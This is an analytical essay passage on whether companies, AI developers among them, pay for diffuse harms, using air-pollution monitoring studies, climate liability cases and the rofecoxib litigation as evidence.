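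A developer who trains a system to maximize the time people spend with it is doing something like turning the dial toward profit. But the experiment does not fit the neglect view neatly, because most people who turned the dial that way must have suspected what the software would do. They wanted the money and did not have to say how to get it. A company might treat diffuse harm the same way, and its internal documents would then contain no sign of a plan, so the lack of an incriminating memo would not show that the company had no motive. However, none of these experiments varied the number of victims, so they do not show that people cheat more when the harm is spread out.

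### The case that the bill arrives

Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Supporters of the exposure view have several such reasons to expect AI companies to pay for the kinds of harm that earlier industries avoided paying for.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that tort law covers any activity that no statute exempts, so it probably covers AI already and courts are only working out how to apply it. He warns that AI companies could soon face massive liability and urges them to seek a compromise, because he fears that lawsuits could halt software innovation. One of his examples is the liability of the social media company Snap for a filter that displayed users' speed, which he says led to gruesome car accidents. But a car crash is an attributable harm, so this example is weak evidence that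 liability will reach diffuse harms.

A chatbot company can save every conversation, whereas an asbestos company had no record of who breathed in its fibers. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats detailed, timestamped logs as part of reasonable design. It notes that the company most likely to be sued also controls the logs, and proposes that when logs are missing or altered, courts either assume the originals would have hurt the company's case or shift the burden of proof to the company.

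Companies would then have a reason to keep records but not necessarily to study them. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a system's logs or a company's risk assessments identified a potential harm, the law should treat the developer as having known about it. A developer that looked for slow harms and found one would therefore weaken its legal position. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, so he wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate them properly.

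Class actions can make small, widespread harms worth suing over. If a chatbot causes a million people to overpay by $20 each, none of them will hire a lawyer, but a class action on behalf of all of them is worth $20 million. *Operational Agency* cites one class action in which a court preliminarily approved $141.8 million in settlements with 27 defendants. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". He has a financial interest in saying so, but that same interest leads firms to file these cases.

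A class action reduces the cost of suing, which helps most when every member can show a small financial loss. It helps the families of the 110 chatbot users who died much less, because suing together would not raise the 9% chance that the chatbot caused any given death.

A state attorney general can often sue under consumer protection law without naming anyone who was injured. Axios reported in August 2026 that more than a dozen attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Union can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain uses of AI or to label AI-generated content, but those fines do not rise with the amount of harm a product does.

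Legislators can also adapt liability to AI systems with several contributors. Under a 2026 Colorado law described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, courts hearing certain discrimination cases divide the fault between the system's developer and the company that deployed it. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts do not always need to understand how an AI system works, since they can infer fault when, for example, a self-driving car runs a red light. Courts can make that inference only when there is a visible event. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI companies strictly liable if judges consider the technology socially useful, so victims would have to prove carelessness.

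**Markets.** The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that people will not keep using a technology they distrust. Its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it says it would lose money if unsafe practices led to a public backlash and the AI market collapsed. This gives investors a longer horizon than a manager who leaves after five years has. But such a fund would have paid out its profits and closed before many asbestos victims fell ill.

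The firm also invests in companies that would pay less under the rules it recommends. It wants lawmakers to consider caps on damages and a final deadline for claims, of the kind some states already set. It would also have each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so victims would not be fully compensated if one defendant were bankrupt. On the exposure view, existing law does catch up with slow harms, but the deadline would make that less likely.

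Even strong supporters of liability accept that it has gaps. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, calls it the best tool for most AI policy problems and wants courts to hold developers strictly liable. He concedes that liability deals poorly with structural harms and long chains of causes, and that nobody would be entitled to sue if AI systems interfered in an election or spread misinformation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle AI harms adequately, partly because these harms are hard to trace to specific design choices.

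The exposure view is therefore most convincing for small financial losses that many people can prove, and for harms that a regulator has the power to punish. It is weakest for statistical harms such as the delayed diagnoses. The verdicts against social media companies and the current lawsuits over chatbots will test how far courts go beyond these easier cases. For liability to improve designs, companies also have to expect it when they design their products. Unexpected liability twenty years later may compensate some victims, but it comes too late to prevent the harm they suffered.

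### When spreading a harm is better for the victims

A developer may have a good reason to prefer diffuse harm, though all three views treat it as a problem. Taking ten dollars from each of a million people is usually less bad than taking ten million dollars from one person, who would be ruined. People buy insurance for the same reason, accepting a small certain loss to avoid a large one.

The philosopher Larry Temkin goes further, proposing that it is generally better for a very large number of people to bear a small burden each than for a few to bear a heavy one, even if the small burdens add up to more. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* discusses his example of a woman who sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage. If she dives in with it on, its battery will slightly pollute water that a million people drink. Suppose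 the brain damage is a burden of 10,000 and the pollution is a burden of 1 for each drinker. The pollution then does a hundred times as much harm in total, but on Temkin's principle she should still dive in at once.

The principle leads to trouble when many people follow it. If 30,000 rescuers each face the same choice and all dive in, each of the million drinkers bears a burden of 30,000, three times what each child would have suffered. Harms from AI products could add up in the same way, with each product slightly reducing its users' attention or judgment and no developer responsible for the total.

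*Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* also rejects the principle for single choices. In its counterexample, ten people have well-being levels from 1 to 10. A change would raise nine of them by 2 and lower the best-off person from 10 to 2. The levels would then run from 2 to 11, one higher at every rank. Temkin's principle still counts against the change, because it puts a heavy burden on one person to spare nine others a light one. The article suggests that people find the principle appealing partly because they tend to ignore small effects on large numbers of people, a tendency Schumacher and colleagues also observed.

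The argument for spreading harm applies only when each person loses little. It does not apply to the chatbot's soothing manner, because each of the ten people it kills loses as much as the user who took the overdose. It does not apply to design B either, because design B's victims are as badly injured as design A's. But a developer that turns one serious harm into many trivial ones may be doing so for its users' sake, so choosing a diffuse harm is not in itself evidence for the steering view.

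### What each view predicts

The best test of the views is how companies respond when circumstances change. The exposure view's predictions assume that companies foresee the eventual cost, while the neglect view's depend on who learns about the harm. If a company discovers a harm that outsiders still cannot trace, the neglect view predicts that it will often act, and the steering view that it will act only if it has some other reason. A charge for diffuse harm is harder to interpret because regulators usually have to measure a harm before they can charge for it. The steering and neglect views therefore both predict an improvement, and only a case in which companies had to measure the harm without paying for it would distinguish them.

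| Change | Steering view | Neglect view | Exposure view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders become better or worse at tracing a harm, but the harm itself stays the same | The company works harder on the harm if it becomes easier to trace, and less hard if it becomes harder to trace | Little changes, unless the company also learns something new about the harm | Little changes, because the company expected to pay anyway |
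| The company could cheaply study a slow harm | It avoids the study if it expects bad news that could reach a court | It runs the study and acts on the results once someone has the job of doing so | It runs the study early, to reduce the eventual bill |
| Regulators begin to charge for a diffuse harm | The harm falls, and the company may shift toward harms that the charge does not cover | The harm falls, but measuring it without a charge would have achieved much of the same | The harm falls only a little, because the company had already allowed for the cost |

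## Air pollution: how firms respond when only traceability changes

A power plant's smoke does about the same damage whether or not a monitor records it. Economists have used this to study how polluters respond when their chance of being blamed changes for reasons unrelated to the harm, such as a shift in the wind or a monitor that runs only on certain days. The steering view predicts that polluters will emit more when their pollution is harder to trace, and the neglect view predicts that they will emit the same amount.

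### Tall smokestacks

The oldest case involves the design of power plants. In 1970, Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act and directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air. States then had to set an emissions limit for each large source that would keep the air around it within the national standards. They checked this with ground-level monitors and models of where a plant's smoke would come down. A coal plant that emitted too much sulfur dioxide could therefore comply either by removing the gas with equipment called a scrubber or by building a taller stack, so that the wind diluted the smoke before it reached the ground.

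Many companies chose to build tall stacks. The US had two stacks higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, according to *Air Quality* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office. A tall stack reduces pollution near the plant but doesn't reduce total emissions. Winds are generally faster higher up, so the pollutants travel farther and have more time to form ozone and fine particles.

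The tall stack also makes the harm more diffuse. Neighbors of a plant with a short stack can see it, and a monitor in their town will show more sulfur dioxide when the wind blows from the plant. If the smoke instead drifts across several states, it mixes with smoke from dozens of other plants and slightly raises the rate of lung disease everywhere it goes. The choice of stack height resembles the choice between designs A and B, although the total harm may also change, depending on how many people live downwind.

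The EPA at first accepted state plans that relied on tall stacks in place of direct limits on emissions, according to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983). It also accepted "intermittent" controls, under which a plant released more pollution when the weather would disperse it. From 1974 on, several appeals courts ruled that a plant could use such methods only after it had cut its emissions as far as it could. The EPA's 1976 guidelines still allowed tall stacks if a plant already had the best control technology or if that technology was economically unreasonable. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that this encouraged polluters to "substitute unlimited stack height for any further control of emissions".

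Congress added section 123 to the Act in 1977, for three reasons according to the D.C. Circuit. Dispersion merely moved pollution to other places, some previously clean. Scientists had linked acid rain in the Northeast and Canada to pollution that traveled long distances. And intermittent controls seemed almost impossible to enforce.

Section 123 restricts the credit a plant gets for stack height when the state calculates how much the plant may emit. It does not restrict the height itself, and it forbids the EPA to do so. The state must ignore any height beyond "good engineering practice", which is roughly what a stack needs to keep nearby buildings from dragging its smoke down to the ground. For newer stacks, the usual formula is *H* + 1.5*L*, where *H* is the height of the nearby building and *L* is its height or width, whichever is smaller. For a boiler house 240 feet high and 300 feet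 wide, this gives 240 + 1.5 × 240 = 600 feet. If the company builds an 800-foot stack, the state must set the limit as if the smoke came out at 600 feet, so the top 200 feet do not raise the limit.

Tall stacks remained for several reasons. Stacks built before the end of 1970 kept their full credit, and a large plant could justify more than 500 feet under the formula. The EPA also took until 1985 to complete its rules for the calculation. GAO counted 284 tall stacks at 172 coal plants as of the end of 2010, with about a third of the stacks in five states along the Ohio River Valley. States could supply height figures for 48 of the stacks built since 1988, and 17 of those were taller than the height that earned credit. Some utility officials said the extra height gave more protection against downdrafts or lifted the smoke over valley walls. Some of the newest stacks were built because plants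 were installing pollution controls and needed a new stack for them. But 56% of the boilers connected to tall stacks still had no scrubber.

The case shows that companies will choose a design that spreads a harm if the rules count only the harm nearby. It is weaker evidence that they wanted to avoid blame. They built the stacks openly, with the EPA's approval, and mainly to avoid the cost of cleaning the smoke. The case also lacks a comparison group. Utilities were building larger plants in these years, and larger buildings need taller stacks, so some of the 180 stacks would probably have been built under any rules.

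### Where companies put coal plants

A company can also site a plant so that its smoke blows away from local monitors. If the wind usually blows from the west, a plant on the eastern edge of a county sends most of its pollution to neighboring counties. *Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2021) found that 57% of US coal-fired generating units are within 5 kilometers of a county border and 25% are within 5 kilometers of a state border. These figures alone are weak evidence that companies choose sites to export pollution, because power plants need water and rivers often form borders.

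Morehouse and Rubin compared the area downwind of each plant, within its home county or state, with the area upwind, because a river can explain why a plant is near a border but not why the border is so often on the downwind side. Coal plants had a significant tendency to be in places that reduced the downwind area, but natural gas plants, which face much less regulatory pressure over their emissions, did not. The choice of site greatly affects what local monitors record, since the researchers' simulations suggest that 99% of coal plants' emissions leave the home county within six hours.

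The Clean Air Act made little difference to this pattern, which is the main difficulty for the steering view. If companies chose these sites to avoid federal air standards, the tendency should have become stronger once there were standards to avoid. Avoiding complaints and lawsuits from neighbors is an older motive that would produce the same pattern. Pressure from county officials who did not want smoke over their own towns would also produce it, and a plant's location does not reveal who chose it. Gas plants are also an imperfect comparison, because they have to be near pipelines and companies built many of them later.

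### How coal plants respond to the wind

The wind changes from day to day while a plant's site and stack stay the same. *Go with the Wind* (Sun, 2025) used these changes to study coal plants from 2011 to 2022. Sensors inside the stacks measured each plant's emissions. Sun also calculated daily how well the wind kept each plant's smoke away from the nearest monitor in a national network.

The measure is cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂), where *θ*₁ is the direction from the monitor to the plant and *θ*₂ is the direction the wind is blowing toward. It equals 1 when the wind carries the plant's smoke directly away from the monitor, −1 when the wind carries it directly to the monitor, and 0 when the wind blows perpendicular to the line between them. Its standard deviation is 0.72.

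| Effect of a wind one standard deviation more favorable to the plant | Sulfur dioxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| All coal plants | 0.8% more | 0.4% more |
| Coal plants in the same state as the nearest monitor | 1.19% more | 1% more |
| Coal plants in a different state from the nearest monitor | no significant change | no significant change |

A shift from the least to the most favorable wind is a change of 2, or about 2.8 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional, the average plant would then emit about 2.2% more sulfur dioxide.

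On these days, the plants emitted more sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides per unit of fuel, but they did not burn more fuel or generate more electricity. This suggests to Sun that they partly turned off their pollution controls, which would save money because the equipment uses electricity, water and steam. Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of fuel did not change, as one would expect, since plants usually have no equipment to remove carbon dioxide.

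The differences between plants also suggest a motive. The response was stronger in counties that already violated the air standards, where another bad reading could be costly, and among plants with few other polluters nearby. Sun's likely explanation for the second pattern is that regulators can more easily trace a high reading to an isolated plant, so it has more to gain from a helpful wind than a plant in a crowded industrial area, which is hard to single out on any day.

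Nobody saw an operator turn off a scrubber, so the mechanism is an inference. Wind from some directions might instead bring damp or hot air that makes the equipment less effective. But Sun adjusts for the weather, and it is hard to see why such an effect would stop at a state line. The gas plants' lack of response to the wind is weaker evidence than it seems, because burning natural gas produces hardly any sulfur dioxide.

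Sun's result is the best evidence here for the steering view, because the plants' behavior changed with the chance of a bad reading while the owners' knowledge stayed the same. Sensors in the stacks gave the owners hourly emissions data, which the government also received. The plants were avoiding the readings that decide whether a county meets the standards or has to impose stricter rules, rather than concealing their emissions from the government.

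### Monitors that run one day in six

The EPA allows many sites that measure particle pollution to operate only every sixth day. This costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA has published the calendar a year in advance. The monitored day falls on a different day of the week each time, and neither the weather nor business follows a six-day cycle. If nobody reacted to the schedule, the air would on average be equally clean on monitored and unmonitored days.

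*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) tested this with 13 years of satellite data. Around sites on the six-day schedule, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit and almost zero when its air had recently been good. There was no gap around sites that took measurements every day, and at six-day sites it disappeared once the monitor was retired.

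The retired monitors also helped Zou work out how polluters responded. They seem to have cut back on monitored days without polluting more on the others. The schedule therefore probably did not increase total pollution, and people near the monitors may have breathed slightly cleaner air one day in six. The harm came from the official record, which made the air look cleaner than it was and could spare a county from having to clean it up.

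The satellite data cover a whole area, so they cannot show who cut back. The satellite also passes only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures haze in the whole column of air above the ground. The EPA uses monitor readings to judge counties, not individual factories, so one factory among many has little reason to act alone. Zou found that local governments may have helped to coordinate the response. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less. Industry probably played a part as well. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in counties with many manufacturers of wood products, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they can slow down for a day.

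### What local governments did

State and local agencies run the monitors, so they can also affect the record by turning one off. In September 2013, aides to New Jersey's governor closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, which caused days of traffic jams. A particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse stopped working during the same period and stayed off for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

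Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether the firehouse monitor was more likely to miss readings on polluted days. They used the city's pollution alerts to identify days when officials expected dirty air. The monitor normally delivered data on 88% of scheduled days, but this rate fell by 28 percentage points on the days of the 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014. Agencies have considerable room to skip readings, because a monitor may typically miss up to a quarter of those scheduled in any three months.

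Mu and colleagues then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. At the usual 5% threshold, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by chance even if every agency were honest. The researchers therefore compared each monitor's record with what it would have shown if the alerts had fallen on random dates, and corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was violating the air standards.

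EPA staff suggested an innocent explanation to the researchers: agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a period of heavy pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed the peaks that the maintenance was supposed to prepare for. They estimate that particle levels were above 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the annual standard at the time, on 23% of the missing days at the suspicious sites. One such day would not have been a violation, because the standard applied to an average over several years, but leaving out many of them lowers the average.

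The EPA's internal watchdog later did its own analysis in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (EPA OIG, 2025), using alternative measurements to estimate pollution when monitors were off. Fine particle pollution was about 4% higher on offline days at sites that run daily and 9% higher at sites that run one day in three. Only about 36% of the sites that run intermittently had worse air on average when they were offline. Among the sites with worse air when offline, 18% would have shown that their area violated the standards if the missing pollution had counted.

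EPA OIG cautions that these results do not indicate malicious behavior at any particular site. A daily monitor is scheduled to run every day, so its gaps come from breakdowns, repairs or a decision to switch it off. Wildfire smoke could clog a filter and produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. EPA OIG recommended that the EPA stop publishing the schedule and regularly compare monitors with other data, and the agency agreed to both. The first recommendation would apply equally to an AI audit if the developer knew its date in advance.

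The monitor shutdowns are evidence about public agencies, not companies. Local officials faced penalties if the readings were bad, and they controlled the readings. Factory owners also benefit from missing readings, but these studies don't show that owners asked for the shutdowns.

### Charging for what leaves the stack

All these responses are small compared with the overall fall in emissions. Sun reports that average sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions from US power plants fell by more than 90% between 1995 and 2022. A plant that emitted 100 tons of sulfur dioxide a day in 1995 would have emitted less than 10 in 2022. Raising that by 0.8% on a day with a favorable wind adds less than a tenth of a ton. Polluters evidently took advantage of gaps in monitoring, but this did not prevent the large overall decline.

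The improvement came partly because the government began to charge for sulfur dioxide where it left the stack. Under the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 and took effect in 1995, a power company has to surrender a permit, called an allowance, for each ton it emits. The government issues a limited number of allowances, and companies can buy and sell them. If an allowance costs $150 and a scrubber can remove a ton for $100, the company saves $50 a ton by using the scrubber. A taller stack or a site near the border does not change that calculation, because the company pays for each ton it emits, wherever the wind takes it.

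Like a fine, the charge does not require proof of specific causation. Its disadvantage is that a firm pays the same for a ton emitted upwind of a large city as for a ton emitted upwind of an empty plain, although pollution near the city does much more damage.

The charge cannot account for the whole 90%. The program's final cap, 8.95 million tons a year, was about half of what power plants emitted in 1980, and emissions eventually fell far below it. Cheaper rail transport had already made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming attractive to plants farther east, so part of the early reduction would have happened anyway. Later regulations required many plants to install controls regardless of the price of an allowance, and cheap natural gas replaced a lot of coal.

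As emissions dropped below the cap, companies no longer needed all their allowances, and the price collapsed. At the EPA's 2012 auction, allowances sold for less than a dollar a ton. This helps to explain Sun's result. When the wind was more favorable by one standard deviation, the average plant emitted an extra 172 pounds of sulfur dioxide, and the allowances for it cost less than a dime at that price. Some plants also needed allowances under a newer regional program, so the charge was not quite zero everywhere. Still, these plants measured a harm while paying almost nothing for it, so their behavior can help separate the steering and neglect views. They polluted more when the wind was right even though their emissions were measured, which favors the steering view, though the effect was only around 1%.

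### Carbon dioxide

Coal plants also measure their carbon dioxide, but the US has no national charge for it. Carbon dioxide spreads evenly through the atmosphere, so a ton warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, and much of that warming lasts for centuries. Companies cannot use a tall stack to reduce their local share of the blame, and they don't need to, because the harm is already global. After 1995, carbon dioxide emissions from US power plants fell much less than sulfur dioxide emissions did. The lack of a charge is one possible reason, but carbon dioxide is also far more expensive to remove from smoke.

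Researchers can fairly easily work out how much a fossil fuel company has contributed to emissions. They look up how much coal, oil and gas it has produced and calculate how much carbon dioxide the fuel released when burned. They then run a climate model twice, once with all the world's emissions and once without the company's. The difference between the two runs is the warming due to the company. They use another model to translate this warming into local changes, such as hotter heat waves, and economic data from past hot years to estimate the money lost.

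Each step adds uncertainty, especially the last. The method also depends on a moral choice about whether to assign the emissions to the company that sold the fuel, the power plant that burned it, or the customers who used the electricity.

The threshold rule would be an obstacle even with a perfect study. Suppose a certain kind of heat wave used to occur once in 100 years and now occurs once in 20. The relative risk from all warming is 5, so warming accounts for 80% of such heat waves. Suppose also that one company produced 2% of the emissions and caused 2% of the added risk. Without its emissions, the risk would have risen to 4.92 times the old level instead of 5. The relative risk due to the company is 5 / 4.92, or about 1.02, which is far below the threshold of 2. Under proportional liability, the company would pay about 1.6% of the damage from each heat wave, which might still be a very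 large sum.

Local governments have nevertheless sued. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought the most important case, against ExxonMobil and Suncor, in 2018. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that the case had not reached trial when the Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026. The companies argue that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act prevent a local government from using state law to sue over global emissions, and the Trump administration supports them. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception, which makes it more like the lawsuits against tobacco companies.

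Several justices doubted the constitutional argument. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people can often sue in their own state over harm from conduct elsewhere. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the companies' principle was close to a question of causation, which a state court could settle by examining the facts. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh referred to a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from other states. The court may also decide that it is too early to rule, since the Colorado courts have not finished with the case. The court had not announced a decision by early December. According to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026), the ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead.

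New York tried a different approach, which did not require anyone to sue. Under a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, the state would collect $75 billion over 25 years from companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024. According to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026), each company would pay in proportion to its share, regardless of fault, and the money would fund projects such as flood protection. A company with 4% of the covered emissions would owe $3 billion, or $120 million a year. This closely resembles proportional liability, except that regulators would divide the bill without deciding which company caused which flood.

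The law would compensate the public more than it would change companies' behavior. Because it charges companies for past emissions, a company cannot reduce the amount it owes by polluting less now. The law would give it a reason to cut emissions only if it expected the state to charge it again later.

New York has not been able to collect anything so far. A federal judge struck down the law on August 31, 2026 (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). She ruled that it would in effect regulate greenhouse gases, which the Clean Air Act leaves to the federal government, and that it interfered with foreign affairs. A second federal judge blocked the law in September on similar grounds, and the state appealed both rulings in October. Experts cited in Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* say the Supreme Court's decision in the Boulder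 case may matter more than either ruling. Better attribution studies would not have saved the law, because both judges based their rulings on whether a state has the power to impose such a charge.

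## Medicines: what companies choose to find out about slow harms

Coal plant operators knew how much sulfur dioxide their plants emitted because sensors in the stacks measured it. A drug company often doesn't know whether a medicine causes a slow or common harm, and may have to follow thousands of patients for years to learn. It can therefore decide how much to find out, and the three views predict different choices.

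### A rare injury and a common one

In 1957, the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Around ten thousand of their children had severe birth defects, often with hands or feet growing almost directly from the trunk. This limb defect is so rare that most doctors had never seen a case. In 1961, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney each noticed several cases and connected them to the drug, mainly by asking the mothers what they had taken. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks of Lenz's warning.

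From 1999 to 2004, Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis painkiller that caused heart attacks. A heart attack in a 70-year-old does not seem unusual to a doctor, and many people who took rofecoxib already had heart trouble. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* reports that 68.8% of older patients on arthritis drugs in Western Australia in 2000 also took drugs for cardiovascular disease, and that the early rofecoxib trials had largely left such patients out.

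Doctors could thus trace thalidomide's harm without a formal study, though it took them four years. For rofecoxib, they needed large trials.

### How many patients it takes to see a harm

Suppose researchers give a drug to one group of people and a placebo to another group of the same size. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

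*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two groups' rates of illness and *d* is the difference between them. Luck alone makes the gap between the groups vary, with a standard deviation of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To meet the usual standard, the true difference must be about 2.8 times as large as that. Solving for *n* gives 15.7*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², which statisticians round up to 16.

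If 1% of people get the illness without the drug and 2% with it, *p* is 0.015 and *d* is 0.01, so each group needs 16 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 0.0001 = 2,364 people. Detecting a smaller difference requires far more people.

| Rate without the drug | Rate with the drug | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,400 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,900 |
| 1% | 1.2% | about 43,500 |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 166,000 |

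Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before they sell it. They would probably notice if the drug doubled a 1% risk, but miss a rise from 1% to 1.2%, which would injure an extra 20,000 people if ten million took the drug. If thalidomide harmed one in five children exposed during the critical weeks and the defect was otherwise almost unknown, a sample-size formula suggests that comparing about 36 exposed pregnancies with 36 unexposed ones would have been enough to detect the harm, although the formula is only a rough guide for groups that small.

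### What Merck learned, and when

Some Merck scientists worried about rofecoxib's effects on the heart from early in its development, according to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). Krumholz, Hines and colleagues wrote the paper after studying court documents at the request of people suing Merck.

Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to show that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial enrolled 8,076 patients, and those on rofecoxib had about half as much serious stomach damage. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. By the formula, detecting a difference that large takes about 3,000 people per group, and VIGOR had about 4,000.

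Because the trial had no placebo group, Merck could argue that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that rofecoxib had caused none. To explain the whole gap between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. A trial comparing rofecoxib with a placebo in patients at risk of heart disease could have settled the question, and Merck considered one. According to a slide for a May 2000 meeting of its executives, which became public after rofecoxib was withdrawn, there was no compelling marketing need for such a study and the implied message was unfavorable.

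Merck submitted VIGOR's results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, in June 2000. The version published in a medical journal that November left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, which had happened after the trial's cutoff date for heart problems. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's patients showed significantly more deaths on rofecoxib. Merck neither told the FDA about this analysis nor published it promptly, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the FDA to request more safety testing, but it asked only for precautions on the label. Those appeared in April 2002.

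The decisive evidence came from another trial, APPROVe, which tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent growths in the colon from coming back. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report that 46 of the 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for the time each patient spent in the trial, the relative risk was 1.92. The two groups had similar rates of these events for the first 18 months. The formula gives about 1,750 people per group, so APPROVe was somewhat too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, within days of learning the results.

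Merck has denied acting improperly, and its spokesman Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, wrote that its marketing gave balanced information about the risks. Merck's own trials produced the main evidence against the drug, so it did not avoid research altogether. But it designed those trials to support new claims about rofecoxib's benefits, and for four years it completed no trial designed to test the drug's risk to the heart. This fits the steering view's prediction that a company will avoid a study that may bring bad news. The slide, however, gives sales as the reason and does not mention lawsuits.

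Researchers can also miss a common harm without any such motive. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain heart-rhythm drugs to patients who had survived heart attacks, and when some of those patients died, heart disease seemed the obvious cause. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* cites an estimate that the drugs killed about 50,000 Americans a year. In an early trial of one of them, nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo, but the researchers did not publish the result until 1993. They then explained that they had attributed the deaths to chance and that the manufacturer had already dropped the drug for commercial reasons. On this account, the delay was due to neglect rather than an attempt to protect a product.

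### What the heart attacks cost Merck

FDA scientist David Graham estimated that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US, according to HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease*. Worldwide estimates are much less certain. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests there may have been 1.3 million extra cases, multiplying APPROVe's excess of 16 cases per 1,000 patients by the 80 million people who took the drug. This figure is probably far too high, because patients in APPROVe were meant to take rofecoxib for three years, while many ordinary users took it for a few weeks.

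Few of these people could have shown that the drug caused their own heart attack. In APPROVe, the relative risk was 1.92, so if a patient in the rofecoxib group had a heart attack or stroke, there was a 48% chance that the drug had caused it, just below the level that the threshold rule requires. The margin of error for the relative risk ran from 1.19 to 3.11, which puts that chance anywhere from 16% to 68%. In Graham's study, the relative risk was about 1.5 at lower doses and 3.6 at higher ones, so a strict court would have compensated only the people on high doses.

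By early 2007, nearly 30,000 people had made claims against Merck over rofecoxib, and the company had promised to fight each one separately. It won most of the cases that reached juries. In 2011, the Texas Supreme Court overturned a verdict for the family of a man who had taken the drug for less than a month, because the family had no reliable studies showing that use like his more than doubled the risk.

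In November 2007, however, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims, without admitting that rofecoxib had caused the claimants' injuries. Claimants had to document a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery, and show that they had received at least 30 pills and had probably been taking the drug within two weeks of the event. They did not have to prove that the drug had caused it. Administrators awarded more points to claimants who were younger, had used the drug longer or had worse injuries, and fewer to those who smoked or had high blood pressure or other risk factors. The result resembled proportional liability, because claimants whose injuries had more alternative explanations received less.

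The settlement comes to between $35,000 and $55,000 for each extra case, based on Graham's estimates. That supports the exposure view, since Merck paid for a statistical harm within a few years, but it paid far less per case than courts usually award for a fatal heart attack. Merck also lost a product with annual sales of about $2.5 billion, and its shares fell by more than a quarter on the day it withdrew the drug.

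Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* reports that the lawsuits also brought out some 20 million pages of internal documents. Anything Merck had written about the heart could help the plaintiffs, so other manufacturers could reasonably conclude that studying a risk is legally dangerous.

### The reward for not knowing

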